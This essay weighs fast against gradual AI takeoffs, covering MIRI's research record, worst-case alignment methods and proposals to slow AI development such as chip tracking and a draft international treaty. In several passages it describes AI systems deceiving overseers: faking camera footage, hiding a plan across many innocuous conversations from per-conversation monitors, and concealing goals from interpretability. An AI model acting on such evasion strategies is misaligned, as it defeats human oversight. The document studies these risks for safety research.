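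His warning is psychologically sound, but it doesn't refute the arithmetic. People can work on an unlikely scenario without believing in it, as long as they keep weighting the work's value by the scenario's probability. The warning also applies to fast-takeoff work. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest assuming a fast takeoff because early work matters most there, which is the same kind of bet, even though the assumption is unpleasant. The bet is reasonable if p is 0.3, but it becomes a bad one if a researcher must also assume that the takeoff comes soon, that the AI resembles the one in their theory, and that its developers will listen.

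*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the goal of maximising log-odds for the sake of argument, but objects to the "die with dignity" mindset, which its author finds demotivating. In card games, a player's outs are the cards that could still win the game. The objection is about motivation and doesn't address which outs are worth playing for.

### MIRI's research record

MIRI provides some of the best evidence on how far theory can get without trial and error, because it took that approach for years. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) dates its focus on "agent foundations" to 2013, and it set out a technical agenda in 2014. It wanted to understand reasoning, planning and self-modelling well enough for people to design a powerful AI they understood. In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new, more engineering-heavy programme, much of it unpublished. There, MIRI was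 looking for new foundations for AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections by which nearly all modern AI systems learn.

Three years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was slow progress. He wrote that alignment research has a deadline, so work that goes too slowly isn't worth continuing.

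By 2024 MIRI had made public communication and policy its priority. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. MIRI thought such policy efforts were very unlikely to save people, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. One staff member dissented, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that regulators needed technical work on safety standards.

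This record should lower estimates of tractability. Suppose that theoretical work on alignment is either tractable, in which case a programme like MIRI's has a 50% chance of success, or nearly hopeless, in which case it has a 2% chance. Someone who began at even odds should lower the chance that it is tractable from 50% to 34% after one failure and 21% after two, which is a real drop but much smaller than fiftyfold.

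It isn't clear that MIRI failed twice, either. The 2020 statement was about the programme that began in 2017, and MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size and continued to publish that team's results. One reader of the 2024 update thought the field had seen too few attempts to justify despair, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever formed an original line of attack. Many of them shared the same background assumptions. Physics looked stuck for the decades physicists spent looking for the ether, until Einstein dropped that assumption. If so few people have tried, doubling the effort would also take few people.

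MIRI's 2017 programme could save lives in a fast takeoff only if its theory was right, MIRI finished in time, and the leading developers built their AI on it. If each of these had a one in three chance, the programme had one chance in 27 of succeeding, and its 43-fold advantage would fall to 1.6. Research for a gradual takeoff faces similar conditions but has more time to meet them. The leading companies went on to build their systems with gradient descent, so even a correct theory might have gone unused.

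MIRI's record is weaker evidence about other kinds of work. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a staff member said its past projects couldn't help outsiders much in judging the next ones, because the organisation planned to try new things. Researchers can also prepare for a fast takeoff without relying on pure theory. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* recommends "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in a known way so that they can check whether a repair works. Researchers hope to use them to test a whole training process in advance, so that developers could later trust it on a system they can't evaluate. The essay also recommends interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because a more capable model may get better at acting aligned without getting better at hiding its thoughts.

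Work of this kind lets researchers do trial and error before the takeoff. In the discussion of his essay, Wentworth agreed that making hidden problems visible enough to iterate on is one of the main approaches. Nobody knows how well the lessons will hold for far more capable systems, but the outcome of a fast takeoff is probably more responsive to this work than to MIRI's kind of theory. A reasonable guess is that it is 5 to 50 times less responsive than the outcome of a gradual takeoff, and that a gradual takeoff would attract 10 to 100 times as much useful work. A unit of work then counts between a tenth as much and nine times as much in the fast case as in the gradual one.

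### Takeoffs that are both soon and fast

That range covers fast takeoffs in general, and the date of the takeoff makes a large difference within it. Forethought's analysis is relevant, although it compares dates for the full automation of AI research and not takeoff speeds. Besides neglectedness, it considers how much people's resources could grow before then. The effective altruism community, which funds a good deal of safety work, has grown by about 10–25% a year. At that rate, resources set aside in 2027 would be two to six times as large by 2035.

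If yearly safety work kept growing at 10–25%, it would be 6 to 69 times today's level by 2045. Even a takeoff that began then and lasted only a week wouldn't be neglected in the way Cotton-Barratt and Ord have in mind, because researchers would have had almost two decades to prepare. A year of work done now would be a small part of the total. Their argument is therefore strongest for a fast takeoff that comes within a few years.

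An early fast takeoff is less likely than a fast takeoff at any date, but perhaps not by much. Forethought expects takeoffs to be faster if full automation comes early, partly because AI can improve software faster than it can expand chip production, and companies will probably automate the software work first. Safety researchers also have unusually close ties to the leading AI companies now, so those companies are more likely to adopt the researchers' work. Forethought expects this influence to decline as the field gets more crowded, governments take more control, or the lead passes to China.

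Another reason Forethought gives for prioritising short timelines is that a less prepared world has more danger left to remove. But greater danger only raises the limit on what work could achieve. If takeoff were two years away, a researcher who already knows the field could still finish a set of experiments on model organisms and get a company to use the results. Someone who first needed two years of training would do better to prepare for a later takeoff, whatever its speed.

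## Whether solutions built for the worst case also protect gradual takeoffs

The calculations so far have assumed that work helps in only one kind of takeoff. If work aimed at fast takeoffs also protected people in gradual ones, researchers could focus on the fast case and lose little if they were wrong about the speed. Yudkowsky made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter of the Oxford University Press book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

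He thought that a sharp jump in an AI's intelligence was the most likely outcome, but he didn't want a plan that would leave people worse off if the jump never came. He worried much more that a plan designed for slowly improving AI could fail catastrophically if one system leapt ahead. So he proposed preparing for the jump. If it didn't come, people could switch to making most AI systems safe, and the technical work would still be useful.

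Yudkowsky also assumed that the AI would have practically unlimited power. In his scenario, an AI learns to design proteins and within about a week has molecular machines that can build almost anything. He admitted making up the details. He treated absolute power as a conservative engineering assumption because it exposes bad designs: "If an AI will hurt you given magic, the Friendliness architecture is wrong regardless."

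### A bridge for tanks

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses a planned toll bridge to show that "conservative" means different things to forecasters and engineers. A conservative revenue forecast assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineering design assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster might assume a slow takeoff, while a cautious designer assumes one that takes weeks or hours. Solutions designed for a fast takeoff should also work in a slow one, just as a bridge designed for tanks can carry minivans, but solutions designed for a slow takeoff might fail in a fast one.

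Rob Bensinger of MIRI repeated the comparison in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*. A reader objected that planning for an AI that invents nanotechnology is like worrying that a bridge will make its traffic go a million times faster. Bensinger replied that he was talking about probabilities like one in ten, and that bridge designers routinely guard against dangers with a probability of one in a thousand or less. That is a good reply to someone who puts p at 0.2 or more, but it only defends preparing for a fast takeoff and doesn't show that the preparation would help in a gradual one.

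Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, gave an example of why a solution built for a fast takeoff might also protect a gradual one. Programmers could watch an AI for unexpected gains in ability and press a pause button when they see one, but this works only if the gains come slowly enough for them to react. Yudkowsky would rather have an AI that notices its own new abilities and stops until somebody approves them, which should be safer at any speed. He compared a design that is safe only when gains are slow to rocket software that crashes when four planets line up. NASA would fix the bug even if the planets weren't due to line up for a century.

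### How much transfer the argument needs

In the running example, a unit of work on fast takeoffs lowers f by 1 percentage point and a unit on gradual takeoffs lowers s by 3. After weighting by probability, these are worth 0.3 and 2.1 points. Let t be the transfer of the fast-takeoff work, measured as the fraction of those 3 points it would achieve if the takeoff turned out to be gradual. A unit of it is then worth

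0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3t = 0.3 + 2.1t

Gradual-takeoff work is worth 2.1 even if none of it transfers to fast takeoffs, so fast-takeoff work is worth more only if t exceeds about 0.86. At t = 1, fast-takeoff work is worth 2.4, and aiming at the fast case sacrifices nothing. At t = 0.5, it is worth 1.35.

Gradual-takeoff work may transfer too. Call its transfer u, the fraction of the fast-takeoff work's effect on f that it would achieve. Let R be how much a unit of work counts in its own kind of takeoff in the fast case, relative to the gradual case, after weighting by probability. In the running example R is 0.3/2.1, or about 0.14. Fast-takeoff work then wins if R + t is greater than 1 + Ru, which is the same as

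R > (1 − t) / (1 − u)

| Transfer from fast to gradual (t) | R needed if u = 0.2 | R needed if u = 0.5 | R needed if u = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 |

When t and u are equal, R must be above 1, the same as with no transfer. Transfer therefore strengthens the case for worst-case work only if that work is more useful in gradual takeoffs than gradual-takeoff work is in the worst case. The comparison of the minivan and the tank is supposed to show that it is. If t is 0.8 and u is 0.2, R only has to be above 0.25. The running example's R is still too low, but most of the range of earlier estimates, from about 0.1 to 9, is above 0.25.

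### Cryptographers and cameras

Christiano thinks a gradual takeoff is more likely, but he has still done worst-case research. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes his search for training methods with no plausible story in which the AI deliberately deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a method, tries to think of such a story, and repairs or replaces the method if he finds one.

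In one of his examples, an AI predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted videos. The AI then carries out the best-rated plan. The method fails if the AI understands the world better than the raters do and finds a plan to secretly take over the cameras and show people convincing fake footage.

Christiano next considers giving the raters AI assistants that point out what they missed. But the AI may have learned things that nobody can break into steps an assistant could check, such as what is happening on a computer that no camera can see. Christiano thinks an AI trained on human ratings would probably deceive people through its cameras eventually, though he is far from certain. He would reject either method even if it were unlikely to fail, as long as there was a plausible story of how it could.

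Christiano's reasons for working this way have little to do with takeoff speed. It is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to predict how it will behave in practice, so researchers can go through ideas quickly. They can also use very simple cases. A commenter on *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* also said that the worst case is often far easier to think about than a realistic one. Christiano's remaining reason, which is closer to Yudkowsky's, is that a method that survives many imagined failures has a good chance of working even if nobody knows what AI will look like or how quickly it will advance.

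Computer security works similarly. Shlegeris (2021) explains in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that cryptographers assume an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does. A method that keeps messages private under that assumption also works when nobody is listening, but one that relies on there being no eavesdropper fails when there is one.

Shlegeris separates this from other reasons to assume the worst that people often confuse with it. One is that an AI may be looking for gaps in its overseers' defences, in which case closing half of them achieves very little. Another is that effort may make the most difference in scenarios that are worse than expected. If the chance of catastrophe falls along an S-shaped curve as alignment research progresses, a little progress reduces it most when it is at 50%. Optimists should therefore focus on surprisingly bad scenarios, and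 pessimists on surprisingly good ones.

This argument about the S-shaped curve doesn't favour fast takeoffs in the running example, because f = 0.8 and s = 0.2 are equally far from 50%. A small step along the curve lowers both by the same amount, and gradual takeoffs are more likely. The argument also has no bearing on whether solutions built for fast takeoffs would work in gradual ones. Somebody could rightly choose fast takeoffs because their effort makes the most difference there, and still produce something useless in a gradual one.

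### When the safe design costs more

An AI that stops for approval whenever it gains an ability would be slower than a rival's AI that doesn't. Researchers call the speed, performance or money given up to make a system safe its "alignment tax". In a gradual takeoff with several developers close together, a high alignment tax could leave a careful developer unable to compete.

Christiano says it really matters whether an aligned method costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as an ordinary one. Software efficiency has recently doubled about once every nine months. At that pace, a developer who waits for better software to offset the extra cost would fall about four days behind at a factor of 1.01 and five years behind at a factor of 101. A developer with a six-month lead could use a design about 1.6 times as expensive without falling behind.

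If software efficiency doubled every month, though, the same six-month lead would let a project entering a fast takeoff use a design that needs 64 times as much compute. The design would be good preparation for a fast takeoff, but its t would be close to zero because no company would use it in a gradual one.

Christiano replies that he rejects a method if he can tell a plausible story in which it is uncompetitive, just as he does if it could produce a deceptive AI. This doesn't require him to believe that governments will fail to act. Shlegeris notes that researchers who look for competitive designs often expect some useful coordination, but want a solution that works without it. Companies also have a reason to accept a slight competitive disadvantage for alignment, since an AI that ignores its owner's instructions is bad for business.

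This reply works for research that actually applies both standards. But a safe and cheap design is harder to find than one that only has to be safe. Researchers who insist on both will probably lower f more slowly, so a smaller R will offset some of the gain in t.

### Plans for one leading project

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter sorts strategies by how many people must cooperate. A "local" strategy needs only a concentrated group, a "majoritarian" strategy needs most people to act, and a single defector can ruin a "unanimous" one. If the first AI to cross some threshold determines the outcome, a local strategy could be enough, because one group only has to get alignment right once, before anyone less careful builds such an AI. In a gradual takeoff, many developers have to get alignment right and keep getting it right as their systems improve.

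Yudkowsky would then switch to a majoritarian strategy. Most researchers don't want to build dangerous AI, so once someone knows how to build safe AI, others will copy the method. Laws could require developers to publish their safety methods, and the safe majority of AI systems might be able to contain the rest.

The claim that solutions built for the worst case also protect gradual takeoffs seems right for technical methods, which are easy to copy if their inventors publish them, but it is less convincing for politics. Yudkowsky himself warns that a movement to change public policy needs decades and enormous effort, and that most such movements fail. A group that has spent ten years preparing to lead the race won't have a movement ready when it learns that the takeoff is gradual.

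He also observes that weapons have usually come before the defences against them. Guns are centuries older than bulletproof vests, and armies used smallpox as a weapon before there was a vaccine. If AI is like this, a safe majority might not be able to contain a few dangerous systems, and the switch would lead to a unanimous strategy, which he considers impossible. His 2001 list of conservative assumptions included a world of many different AI systems in which one bad system among millions could do severe damage, and it treated a single AI as the easy assumption. A plan for one leading project is therefore not a worst-case plan by his earlier standard.

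Such a plan could also make a gradual takeoff more dangerous, for instance if it led several companies to conclude that they must be first. In the running example, raising s by half a point would add 0.35 points to the overall risk after weighting by probability, more than the 0.3 points that a unit of fast-takeoff work removes by lowering f.

### Many aligned systems

Imagining an omnipotent AI is a good way to find out whether a system has dangerous goals. It is a poor way to find failures that happen when many systems and institutions each have limited power, because an omnipotent AI has no competitors and doesn't need anyone's cooperation. Similarly, a bridge strong enough for tanks isn't necessarily safer in an earthquake, where its extra weight adds to the load.

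Gradual disempowerment, in which competition makes people economically and politically unnecessary, could happen even if every AI did what its owner wanted. Forethought lists dangers other than misaligned AI, including a takeover by the people who control a superintelligence, and new weapons such as drone swarms. Perfectly obedient AI could make these dangers worse. The omnipotence test can partly address a human takeover if the designer also asks what an owner might order an omnipotent AI to do, but it can't show what happens when a hundred companies with obedient AI compete for the same customers.

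The earlier breakdown of s shows roughly how much this limits transfer. In that breakdown, the chance of catastrophe was 5% from a decisive lead, 8% from a correlated failure of many AI systems, 5% from gradual disempowerment and 4% from war or misuse. If alignment eliminated the first two dangers and didn't change the others, s would fall from 20% to about 9%. So if gradual-takeoff work reduced all four dangers in proportion, even alignment research that worked equally well at both speeds would have a t of only about 0.57.

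The best reply is that people need alignment before they can solve the other problems. No institution could manage AI systems that were secretly working against it, and trustworthy AI advisers would make it easier to negotiate agreements and notice failing institutions. That is probably true, and it is a good reason to do alignment research in a gradual takeoff. But companies will do a lot of that research because they need AI that follows instructions. They have much less reason to work on how people keep their influence once nobody needs their labour, so an extra researcher might make more difference there.

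### A standard that nothing meets

Yudkowsky admitted in 2001 that designers can always make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. For example, he wasn't sure that any amount of training could determine what the first self-improving AI would turn into if it started out stupid enough.

Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible story of failure at 25–50%. Many people told him this was much too optimistic, since any method would surely fail under some conditions. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only experimental work mattered.

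A strict standard can also lead researchers to discard useful methods. Suppose a training method reduces the share of misaligned systems from 50% to 1%. A researcher who wants a method with no plausible failures should keep looking, but a company in a gradual takeoff should probably adopt this one immediately. Shlegeris's distinctions help to decide between these responses. The method has removed nearly all the danger if the remaining 1% is due to chance, but an AI that is looking for a way through may well find the one that is left.

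Yudkowsky advised against giving up too early, because a large safety margin may be less burdensome than designers expect. Christiano has a better answer. A failed search will probably turn up simple cases in which misalignment looks unavoidable, and other researchers could then work on those. Worst-case research can therefore be useful in a gradual takeoff even if nobody meets the standard. Christiano also recommends running experiments at the same time, and expects the experimental work to end up far larger than the theory even if the theory succeeds.

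### From gradual progress to a sudden jump

A method tested on gradually improving systems also protects against a fast takeoff only if it still works after a sudden jump in capability. Suppose a method has a 95% chance of still working after each doubling of an AI's capability. In a gradual takeoff, developers can repair it whenever it fails, but after a jump of ten doublings with no time for repairs, it has a 60% chance of still working. If the chance per doubling is 80%, the chance after ten is 11%. These figures treat the doublings as independent, but a jump that changed how the AI thinks could break many methods at once.

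*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that poor long-term memory may be holding AI back, and that fixing it could make everything else work much better. An AI with good memory could then spread a plan over a hundred conversations that each look harmless, and developers who check conversations one at a time could miss it.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect progress to be choppy even if none of their specific examples turns out to be right. That is hard to reconcile with the steady rise in Epoch's index, although an average of many benchmarks could rise smoothly while one important ability appeared suddenly.

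Developers could at least practise for a jump by perfecting a method on a model from two years ago, then applying it unchanged to the newest one to see where it fails. Repeating this across several gaps of different sizes would give them a rough estimate of u. The estimate might be too high, because the newest model still couldn't take over the world, but it would be much better than the guesses people use now.

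### Which research transfers

Research programmes differ a lot in how well they transfer to gradual takeoffs. The ratings here are rough judgements, and individual projects could easily be better or worse than their programme's rating.

| Programme | Fast-takeoff work in a gradual takeoff | Gradual-takeoff work in a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of agents | High if it applies to present training methods, otherwise low | High if it doesn't depend on the details of one model |
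| Interpretability | High | Medium |
| Scalable oversight | High for work on its limits, low for simple versions | Low |

Theorists of agents try to explain how goals, planning and self-modification work in any powerful system. MIRI's attempt to replace gradient descent would have been hard to use in a gradual takeoff, because companies weren't going to abandon the method that was making them money. A theory of corrigibility could be more useful there. Max Harms gave his plan an 11% chance of success, and the largest risk in his estimate was confusion about what corrigibility is. If theorists cleared that up, his estimate would rise to 38%.

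If there were no risk of a sudden jump, it would rise from 15% to 50%. If a jump were certain and fatal, it would stay at zero. By Harms's figures, this theory is worth most in a gradual takeoff, even though people usually recommend theory for fast ones.

Interpretability probably transfers best. A tool that can find an AI's intentions when the AI is trying to conceal them should also find them when it isn't. In a gradual takeoff, developers could use interpretability as one of several independent checks, as Anthropic proposed in *Putting up Bumpers*. In a fast takeoff, it might be the only check that doesn't depend on how the AI behaves. However, researchers have to fit interpretability tools to particular models, and a sudden jump in capabilities might leave no time to refit them. Some worst-case researchers assume they will have no such tools, because they want solutions that work even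 if interpretability fails.

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. It suits a gradual takeoff, in which each generation of AI can help check a slightly better one. It has worked better so far than Greenblatt expected, but a jump in capabilities could leave the strongest trusted overseer far behind the system it had to check.

The simple versions of these methods have little value as preparation for a gradual takeoff, because companies will use them anyway. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, Shlegeris came to see the original research on these methods as an attempt to think through the natural limits of what people would do by default. Worst-case research can find those limits, and companies would benefit from knowing them in either a fast or a gradual takeoff.

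People could also prepare AI systems to do alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) thinks this is important because making superintelligence safe may require a great deal of work done quickly. He considers it unwise to rely on the alternatives, though he also wants people to hold back AI's capabilities to make time for the work. This preparation should also help in a gradual takeoff, where better ways of checking an AI's research would still be useful.

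For fast-takeoff work in general, a t of 0.3 to 0.7 and a u of 0.2 to 0.5 seem reasonable. Fast-takeoff work then comes first if R is above a threshold somewhere between about 0.4 and 1.4. The threshold would be 1 if nothing transferred. In the running example R is only 0.14, so the work would need some other advantage, such as being much more neglected. A researcher who isn't sure about R can partly avoid the problem by choosing a project with a high t, such as testing whether interpretability tools can catch a model that researchers have trained to hide its goals.

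## Preventing a fast takeoff or preparing to survive one

A tool that catches an AI's hidden goals can lower f, but it doesn't change p. p depends partly on people's decisions, and someone who plans as though a fast takeoff were certain will never ask how to avoid one. In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought safety researchers had absorbed the advice to aim technical work at fast takeoffs, but had perhaps given too little weight to pushing towards slow ones where possible.

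### Points off p and points off f

Lowering p by Δp moves that much probability from fast takeoffs to gradual ones, which reduces total risk by Δp(f − s). Lowering f by Δf reduces total risk by pΔf. In the running example, lowering p by 5 percentage points reduces total risk by 0.05 × 0.6, or 3 percentage points. f would have to fall by 10 percentage points to achieve the same reduction.

One point off p is therefore worth two points off f here. In general it is worth (f − s)/p points.

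| p | f | s | Points off f that equal one point off p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.17 |

The first row makes prevention look better than it is, because a one-point cut in p removes a tenth of it when p is only 0.1. In the running example, proportional cuts favor reducing f, since halving f saves 12 points and halving p saves 9.

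It's hard to say whether p or f is easier to lower. Technical work probably lowers f a little at a time, while p may depend on a few large yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a campaign has a one in 50 chance of producing a law that halves p. It will almost certainly fail, but its expected benefit is respectable. On average it lowers p by 0.3 percentage points and the total risk by 0.18, as much as a guaranteed cut of 0.6 points in f.

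Slowing a takeoff reduces risk less as s approaches f. For the pessimist with f at 0.95 and s at 0.9, a 5-point cut in p lowers the chance of catastrophe by only a quarter of a percentage point, which explains why MIRI asks governments for a halt rather than a slower takeoff. Suppose a halt has a one in ten chance of being adopted and holding, and would then bring the chance of catastrophe down to 20%. That would lower the pessimist's overall estimate by about 7 points. In the running example, it would lower the estimate by 1.8 points, less than the modest cut in p does.

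A critic in the discussion of *The Problem* made a similar point without the numbers. He said takeoff speed was part of the reason he disagreed with MIRI's call for a halt, and that he would have objected less if MIRI had concluded only that AI is extremely dangerous and survival is uncertain.

### Limits on automated research

The most direct way to prevent a fast takeoff is to limit how quickly AI speeds up AI research. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI once suggested that the leading developers could agree to cap the growth of AI capability at a certain rate per year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes the proposal. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI.)

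Such a cap wouldn't have to be very strict. If every doubling of software efficiency had to take at least three months, ten doublings would take two and a half years, however strong the feedback loop was. In the earlier model with ten fatal flaws, that is enough time for 15 repair cycles.

Somebody would have to measure the doublings, though, and only the company knows how efficient its unreleased software is. The share of research that AI does might be easier to track, but Anthropic used its own models to rate that. A company under a cap would also have a reason to understate that share.

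Controls on releases do almost nothing to address a fast takeoff, because the feedback loop in which models help build their successors can run without customers. According to Fortune (2026), export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for several weeks, and US officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. So the government can already keep a model from customers. But unless the rules forbade it, a company that lost its right to sell a model could still have a million copies of it working on the next one.

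### Counting chips

Chips are much easier to track than ideas. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines TSMC needs. A few governments could therefore slow AI development everywhere by tracking the chips and the number of calculations each training run uses.

Monitoring chips becomes less effective as AI software improves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, inspectors who began by monitoring every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would have to monitor single chips after about two and a half years to keep the same control over what people can build. An H100 has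 three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so inspectors would have to monitor home computers one or two years after that.

Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the invention of the transformer (the design behind modern language models) cut the necessary calculations by a factor of about seven. Chip controls alone can delay a fast takeoff by a few years. A longer delay would also require limits on research, which are far more intrusive.

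### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at MIRI combine prevention and preparation in a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but no others did, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. So they want the agreement to cover every country.

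The proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so nobody could lawfully train a model like it again. People could keep using existing models. Anyone who owns more than 16 H100 chips would have to move them to monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

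At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 calculations in a week or two and 10^24 in two to four years. An owner who stayed under the size limit could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily but not the ban, at least until algorithms improved.

The agreement would also ban research that moves AI towards superintelligence, to keep algorithms from improving. Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers, and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. A new algorithm in one of these runs would be evidence that somebody had broken the rules.

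MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains how enforcement would work. The United States and China would govern by unanimous consent, with a technical body under them. A state asked about a possible violation would have five days to respond. Other members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out cyberattacks or military strikes on a site developing superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement could fail. A country might stay outside it, or join and run a secret project. Because the agreement leaves chips intact, a government that decided to break it openly could move quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might lengthen the time it would need to a decade or more, but the draft keeps them so that people can go on using AI they consider safe.

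Under the draft agreement, a state must give 12 months' notice before leaving. If its researchers already had AI that could double software efficiency every month, the takeoff could be over before the notice period ended. The draft therefore aims to stop development before AI can automate AI research. After that point, inspectors would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones.

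Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that the agreement they drafted would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. Nine months later, AI was doing a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. An agreement adopted now would probably have to be more intrusive.

They also concede that the political will doesn't exist, and that the agreement would give up real benefits, the American lead in AI, and some privacy. More than 50,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, but signing takes almost no effort. MIRI proposes starting with small steps, in which the two countries would promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and would start tracking the chips within their borders. Then they would open secure channels and warn each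 other about large training runs. The early steps seem worth taking even if the later ones never happen, because a government can't slow AI development if it doesn't know where the chips are.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Governments might restrain one another without an agreement. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on data centres. Its proponents think that such sabotage is relatively easy and that the leading powers already face this threat from one another.

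Intelligence services would have to monitor AI projects and recognise a dangerous one in time. This is easier in a gradual takeoff. If a project can go from human-level AI to something far beyond it in two months, its rivals have to notice, agree on what they are seeing, and act within those two months. They would be looking for AI doing research on AI, which from outside looks much like a data centre's ordinary work.

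Deterrence also does little to prevent accidents. A company that thinks its system is harmless isn't making a bid for dominance, and its government may not know that there is anything to deter. Rivals may also mistake a safe project for a threat and attack it. Still, the fear of sabotage might lead governments to negotiate, since monitored limits on AI would appeal to a country worried about both its rivals' AI and their missiles.

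### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown yet.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this distinction is why so many people signed. Someone who considers a slowdown premature can still want the option. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and its signatories include Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. By one count, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

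The signatories disagree about what they want the tools for. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, may soon become urgent. A third signatory, Geoff Penington, mentioned that competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law.

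Soares called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft for 2026. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once. He liked the letter's admission that society may need to buy time, but objected that "emerging risks" could mean either the break-ins of that summer or the end of humanity, and that security measures would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous and thought it needed to be. Daniel Kokotajlo became noticeably more optimistic that people would choose wisely, largely because of the letter.

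Companies say they can't act alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that the pace may soon demand a slowdown, but that no single company can risk slowing down by itself. OpenAI's 11-day stop in September shows that a company can stop alone for a short time, but not that it could stop for long enough to matter while competitors keep going.

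The letter set no threshold or deadline and didn't say who would do the measuring, so it's difficult to say what would count as success. Amodei had written in June that serious risks from AI autonomy might not be far behind the cyber risks already apparent, and he called for a slower pace again in September. A company could comply fully with the White House accord that followed and still automate its research as fast as it liked.

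### The overhang objection

Some people think a pause would make the eventual takeoff faster. While regulators hold back training runs, chipmakers keep making chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms. Once the pause ends, developers can use all of this stored-up capacity, called an overhang, at once.

Its size depends on what the pause covers. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year, as estimated above, and the stock of chips doubles each year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

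| What the pause limits | Stored up after 2 years | Stored up after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 36 times | 7,776 times |
| Training runs and research | 4 times | 32 times |
| Training runs, research and chip production | None | None |

A factor of 7,776 is about 13 doublings, more than the ten used earlier to illustrate a whole takeoff. The real figure would probably be much lower, because researchers need large training runs to learn which algorithms work. But the table shows that the objection is strongest against the politically easiest pause, which bans big training runs and nothing else. MIRI's draft is closest to the middle row, since it would ban the research but let monitored factories keep producing.

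A regulator could also release an overhang gradually. Raising the limit by one doubling every six months would spread 13 doublings over six and a half years. The danger is that the pause collapses or somebody breaks it, so a pause that governments can't enforce may be worse than none.

Some go further and argue for starting the takeoff early. Altman has written that the safest combination is short timelines and a slow takeoff, partly because there is less overhang to use up. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* reconstructs this argument, though its two writers don't work at OpenAI and don't fully accept it. It argues that coordination is easier now, while there are only a handful of leading companies, all Western and mostly willing to talk about safety. It also argues that a month during the takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on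 very powerful systems and governments have something concrete to regulate.

One reader guessed that a pause now would gain six months at today's level of AI but lose three months later on. On those figures, the pause does harm if a later month is worth more than two present ones. Another reader estimated that time during the takeoff is worth ten times as much as time before it, at least for alignment research. If both are right, the pause loses five times as much value as it gains.

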